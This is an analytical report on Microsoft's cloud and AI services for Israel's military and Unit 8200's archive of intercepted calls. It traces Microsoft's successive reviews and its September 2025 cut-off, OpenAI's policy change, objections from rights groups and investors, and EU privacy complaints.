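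An intelligence officer said that when the military wants to arrest someone in the West Bank without a good enough reason, it finds "the excuse" in the archive. Several sources told +972 Magazine that the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks, though the articles do not identify any attack that it stopped. Both defenders and critics of the archive describe officers acting on its contents, which makes this part of the story more credible.

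Microsoft said it had no information about the kind of data Unit 8200 stored and had never been aware of the surveillance of civilians. It described its work with the unit as cybersecurity. But the files suggest its engineers understood that the data would contain raw intelligence, including audio files. The Guardian reported that some employees in Israel, including former members of Unit 8200, appeared to have known what the unit hoped to achieve. Both accounts could be true if staff in Israel knew more than executives in the United States.

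The IDF's denial is harder to believe. After publication, the IDF said that Microsoft "is not and has not been working with the IDF" on storing or processing data, although Microsoft had confirmed in May that it provided IMOD with Azure cloud and AI services. Microsoft later said its own review "found evidence that supports elements of the Guardian's reporting" (quoted in Human Rights Watch, 2025), and in September 2025 it cut off some of Unit 8200's services.

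### From intelligence work to particular strikes

The January records showed that the military was storing more on Azure, but not what it stored. The August report describes what one important unit stored and says the material was used in planning strikes. It does not explain how the military used the AI services. Davies and Abraham wrote in January that it was unclear whether OpenAI's models had played any role in combat or intelligence, and the August articles do not connect GPT-4 to the archive. The officer who told the Associated Press about searching intercepts gave the closest account of such use, but he did not name a model. No insider in any of these reports described how Matspen, Sapir or the Military Advocate General's Corps used what they bought.

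Almost all the witnesses are anonymous, so readers cannot judge their rank, access or motives. Some described their own work, like the officer who searched intercepts. Others repeated what they had heard, such as the claim by some in Unit 8200 that colleagues had used the archive for blackmail. Abraham reported both the January and the August investigations, and some of the same people may have spoken to him for both. The Associated Press did its own interviews, and its source also said the military uses Azure to compile intercepted calls. Together with the leaked files, these accounts make it very likely that Unit 8200 used Azure for this purpose.

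None of the sources tied Azure to an air strike that they identified by date or place. The Associated Press closely examined one strike, the November 2023 bombing of a car in southern Lebanon that killed three girls and their grandmother. An intelligence officer, reconstructing a likely sequence of events, said that AI had probably pinpointed a residence and that the error could have happened at any point. The IDF denied that AI systems were used during the strike itself but would not say whether AI had helped to select the target. Neither the officer nor the IDF mentioned Microsoft.

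## What Microsoft, OpenAI and the Israeli military have said, and what the company's reviews found

In January 2025, Davies and Abraham reported in the Guardian that Microsoft had declined to comment on their findings or answer questions about its work for the IDF. An IDF spokesperson told them, "We won't comment on the subject", and Israel's Ministry of Defense (IMOD) also declined to comment. OpenAI replied, "OpenAI does not have a partnership with the IDF."

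That sentence is consistent with everything in the reports, since the military bought GPT-4 from Microsoft. +972 Magazine reported that OpenAI did not respond to questions about what it knew of the army's use of its products. OpenAI may have known little, since it cannot see what Azure customers submit.

### OpenAI's change of policy

OpenAI's usage policy banned all "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted the ban, as The Intercept reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). When the Guardian asked about the IDF a year later, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the updated policy, which forbade customers to use its products to "develop or use weapons, injure others or destroy property".

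The new rule depends on what customers do with a product, whereas the old one excluded all military work. A soldier who summarises a supply contract with GPT-4 would probably comply with the new rule. Translating intercepted phone calls is a harder case, because the translation itself injures nobody, but an officer may use it to choose a target.

The military began buying GPT-4 in August 2023, about five months before OpenAI dropped its ban on military use. It is unclear whether these early purchases broke OpenAI's rules, because Azure customers sign a contract with Microsoft, and Microsoft has mentioned only its own terms when describing what binds Israel's Ministry of Defense. The reporters cited no document or source linking the end of the ban to the sharp rise in the military's use around that time.

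Both companies have since sought more defence work. In May 2024 Microsoft began advertising OpenAI's tools on Azure as a "paradigm shift" for defence and intelligence organisations. OpenAI later agreed to supply the Pentagon with AI for classified systems. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* rules out using its AI to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions. These limits apply to the US military, not the IDF. The ban on mass domestic surveillance is also narrower than Microsoft's rule, which covers mass surveillance of civilians in any country.

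### May 2025: no evidence of harm

Microsoft first spoke publicly about its wartime work for the Israeli military in an unsigned statement on 15 May 2025. Employees' concerns and media reports had prompted it to conduct an internal review and hire an outside firm to gather more facts. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents. Microsoft (2025) confirmed that it sells Israel's Ministry of Defense (IMOD) software, professional services, and Azure cloud and AI services, including translation. The company said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that IMOD had broken its terms of service.

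Microsoft also disclosed that it had given the Israeli government limited emergency support, beyond its commercial agreements, to help rescue hostages in the weeks after 7 October. The company said it approved some requests and refused others, but did not describe any of them.

Microsoft added that militaries typically use their own software, or that of defence suppliers, for surveillance and operations, and that it had not created or provided such software for IMOD. This could be literally true even if Azure was essential to a surveillance system, because a unit can write the software itself and rent storage from Microsoft, roughly as an intelligence officer had described to +972.

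The finding has a large gap, which Microsoft acknowledged. The company cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers and devices, or what the Israeli government does on other companies' clouds. It wrote that its reviews "by definition" do not cover these situations.

This gap may include the air-gapped purchases, which +972 put at about a third of the total. If the military installed these tools on its own isolated servers, the May 2025 finding reveals almost nothing about the purchases that +972 considered most likely to have been used for combat and intelligence. Microsoft should still have had records of the orders, and engineers who helped with the installation may have known its purpose. The company did not say whether the reviewers had looked into either.

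Microsoft also did not name the outside firm or publish its report, and did not say whether anyone had consulted the Israeli military during the review, according to *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025). Cindy Cohn, executive director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed "a little bit of transparency" but still wanted to know how the military used the services on its own servers. Hossam Nasr, whom Microsoft had fired after he helped organise a vigil for Palestinians at its headquarters, called the statement a "PR stunt".

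### September 2025: Microsoft disables some services

Microsoft opened a second review after the Guardian reported in August 2025 on Unit 8200's archive of phone calls. It hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct the review, with technical help from a consulting firm, and promised to publish the factual findings. It also said that its standard terms prohibit storing phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians.

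On 25 September, Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, gave employees an interim result in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. He wrote that the reviewers had worked from the company's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and had not opened any of IMOD's content, to protect customers' privacy. He said they had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including information about IMOD's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

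Microsoft therefore disabled certain cloud storage and AI subscriptions belonging to one unit within IMOD. Smith did not name the unit, but the Guardian's allegations were about Unit 8200. He also did not say how many of the unit's subscriptions remained active. Microsoft would continue its cybersecurity work for Israel.

Consumption records can't show whether the stored files were phone calls. The emails and internal documents may have been more revealing, but Microsoft has not published them. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information the company could not access. Public evidence of the archive's contents therefore still comes mainly from the journalists' sources and leaked files. Microsoft's finding makes the journalists' account more credible but doesn't prove all of it.

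The first review missed this, although Microsoft presumably had records of the Dutch storage in May as well. One possible reason is that it concentrated on harm to people in Gaza, whereas the second review began with a precise allegation about surveillance. Another is that some staff were not candid. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, attributes the first review's result partly to the silence of those who knew most, but cites no source for this. In *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*, Davies and Abraham (2026) also reported concern at a senior level that some employees in Israel had not been fully transparent with headquarters.

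### June 2026: the final summary

Covington completed its work after September, and in June 2026 Microsoft published a five-page final update. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the law firm's factual findings "remain the same". The company had given IMOD a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms, but the summary does not include IMOD's answer.

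Microsoft announced five measures, some suggested by Covington and some its own:

- More effective human rights checks before it signs contracts for national security work.
- A review of how it oversees employees who hold security clearances from governments outside the United States.
- Periodic reviews of its policies and how it applies them when a project changes or a conflict begins.
- More guidance for employees on acceptable uses and on when to refer a question upwards.
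- A channel through which employees can report concerns about technology, anonymously if they wish.

The measure on clearances addresses a problem already visible in January 2025, when +972 reported that Microsoft employees with security clearance oversaw services for a classified unit in the Prime Minister's Office. A clearance can oblige employees to keep secrets from their managers. People familiar with the inquiry told Davies and Abraham that it had examined conflicting loyalties among staff in Tel Aviv, who had obligations to the company but supported the Israeli military after 7 October. Microsoft has not explained what it would do if a government's secrecy rules directly conflicted with its own.

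In May 2026 Microsoft said that the head of its Israeli business, Alon Haimovich, would leave. Davies and Abraham cited local media reports that his departure followed a controversy over violations of the company's code of ethics, and that several other managers had also left. According to IHRB, Microsoft placed the subsidiary, which had reported to Dubai, under Microsoft France's management. The institute treats these changes as a result of the investigation, but Microsoft does not mention the departures in its summary.

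The company still sells IMOD software, professional services, Azure and Azure AI. The cut-off applied only to the services it disabled in September 2025.

### What the reviews confirm from the January reports

Microsoft designed the second review to test the allegations of August 2025, so it dealt with the January reports only where the two overlap.

| Claim in the January 2025 reports | Microsoft's public position |
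|---|---|
| IMOD buys Azure and AI services, including translation | Confirmed |
| Microsoft's engineers support military units | Confirms "professional services" for IMOD, without hours, prices or units |
| European data centres serve the military | Confirmed for storage in the Netherlands |
| Storage and AI use rose steeply during the war | Gives no figures |
| The military uses GPT-4 through Azure | Does not mention it |
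| About a third of purchases were for air-gapped systems | Does not mention it, but says it cannot see customers' own servers |
| Ofek, Matspen and other named units are customers | Does not mention them |
| The services supported combat and intelligence | Found no evidence of harm in May 2025 |

The confirmation about European data centres is useful because only Grim and Ahmed had reported on them in January. Microsoft has not disputed the other claims in these documents, but its silence is weak evidence that they are true, because companies rarely discuss a customer's consumption and Microsoft had confidentiality reasons not to publish IMOD's.

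Microsoft's main statement in May 2025 was that it had found no evidence of harm or of a breach of its terms. In its June 2026 summary, the company neither repeated nor withdrew that statement. The claim about the Israel Ministry of Defense's compliance is hard to maintain after the decision to disable services. The claim about harm could still stand, since storing someone's calls is different from using them to plan an air strike, although three Unit 8200 sources told reporters that officers had done both.

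In August 2025 the IDF denied that Microsoft was storing or processing its data, which conflicts with the evidence of storage in the Netherlands that Microsoft reported the next month. The IDF may have meant that Microsoft only rented out space and did not handle the data, or that the customer was formally IMOD and not the IDF. Either way, the denial would not rebut the reports, which were about military units storing data on rented servers. Microsoft's account deserves more weight because the company had the billing records and was admitting something embarrassing.

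### Objections from rights groups and investors

Human rights groups welcomed the September decision but considered the review too narrow. Amnesty International (2025) called on Microsoft to investigate all its contracts, sales and transfers of surveillance and AI technology to Israel. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) describes a letter, published in October, in which several groups asked the company to suspend any business that contributes to grave abuses by the military or other Israeli government bodies. The reported facts support their point about scope, since Microsoft acted against only one of the eleven units named in the January reports.

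Amnesty, the EFF and three other groups wrote to Microsoft again in the spring of 2026. Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud* set out nine questions and asked for answers by 15 May. The questions included what business Microsoft still had with Unit 8200, whether it had restricted the military's access to AI, and how it would provide a remedy to Palestinians harmed by its services. The June summary covers future checks on contracts but does not answer these three questions.

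The letter goes further than the evidence in places. Its signatories say the 19,000 hours of engineering support went to intelligence units such as Unit 8200 and Unit 9900, but Davies and Abraham had reported that IMOD bought the hours for a wide range of units. The signatories also argue that the leaked usage figures, together with the archive of calls, "strongly suggest" direct support for lethal operations. Sources' accounts of officers consulting the archive before air strikes are better evidence of such support than the figures.

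There is also a dispute over how much Microsoft should publish. On 7 December 2026, the evening before Microsoft's annual meeting, a coalition of legal and human rights groups sent its second warning in a year. According to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026), the groups see a "reasonable and credible basis" for concluding that Microsoft's contracts contribute to genocide and other atrocity crimes. They demanded an independent investigation of all its contracts with the Israeli government and the full report that they say it promised. Microsoft had promised only to share Covington's "factual findings". These take up a few sentences of the summary and do not specify which parts of the Guardian's reporting the evidence supported. Outsiders cannot tell whether the findings are brief because Covington found little or because Microsoft disclosed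 little of what it found.

Some investors had similar concerns. At Microsoft's annual meeting in December 2025, shareholders voted on a proposal for a report on how well the company's human rights checks prevent customers from misusing its products. The board opposed the proposal, and it did not pass.

IHRB wrote that Microsoft had acted more consistently with its own standards and with what human rights law expects of companies than Palantir, a US supplier of military software, had. But it noted that Microsoft had acted in response to outside journalism rather than its own staff's objections.

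### The Israeli objection

Israeli critics object to Microsoft's power to cut off the services. In an article for the Israel Democracy Institute, a research centre in Jerusalem, one author argued that a foreign supplier's ability to do this endangers Israel's security. If a unit relies on a foreign company's platform for intelligence, the company can remove that capability during a war for reasons unrelated to the unit's needs.

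Emelia Probasco, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had told the Associated Press after the May statement that it was remarkable for a company to dictate terms of use to a government in the middle of a conflict. She compared it to a tank manufacturer telling a country how it may use its tanks. The comparison understates the supplier's power, because a cloud provider, unlike a tank manufacturer, can disable its product remotely after delivery.

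The damage from the cut-off is uncertain. In its summary, Microsoft cited public reports that IMOD apparently planned to move the data to a competing cloud platform. If the move succeeded, the unit may have lost little beyond time and money. This would weaken the claim of immediate danger, but it would also mean Microsoft's decision did little to protect the people whose calls the unit had stored. The long-term risk would remain if the new supplier could also cut the unit off. Microsoft seems to have had such worries in mind when it said its new measures should also improve "predictability for our customers".

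### Complaints to European regulators

Data protection authorities may be able to learn more than Microsoft's own reviewers because they can demand information from companies. Microsoft has its European headquarters in Ireland, and the Irish Data Protection Commission confirmed in December 2025 that it was assessing a complaint against the company, according to AFP's *Microsoft faces complaint in EU over Israeli surveillance data* (2025). The complaint, from a non-profit organisation, alleged that Microsoft had illegally stored data on Palestinians for Israeli military surveillance.

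Ekō and The Rights Forum filed their Dutch complaint about the permit app Al Munasseq on 7 December 2026. i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026) cites a Politico report that a Microsoft whistleblower's internal documents link the app to data held at the company's facility in Middenmeer. For certain violations of EU privacy law, regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its annual global turnover.

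Besides excessive storage, the groups' complaint alleges that the app can access more personal data than it needs and shares data with Israeli intelligence services. Permit holders must prove they have returned to the West Bank by sending a selfie with GPS switched on, according to *Israëlische apartheids-app voor Palestijnen draait op Nederlandse Microsoft-servers*, an article on the Dutch opinion site Joop. Nimrod Adam, a technologist at Amnesty's Security Lab, found that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands consistently processed requests for functions ranging from surveillance to authentication.

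This technical check supports the claim about where the processing happens, but the evidence for the most serious uses is weaker. Federalna reported that a technical review cited by the groups found the app's permissions could allow round-the-clock tracking, but that the groups described this as a high-risk capability, not proven use. Microsoft said it would investigate and respond directly to any questions from regulators.

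The groups also want the Dutch authority to work with its Irish counterpart. Joop wrote that Caspar Veldkamp promised in 2025, when he was Dutch foreign minister, to examine the role of data storage in the Netherlands, but that neither he nor his successors followed up.
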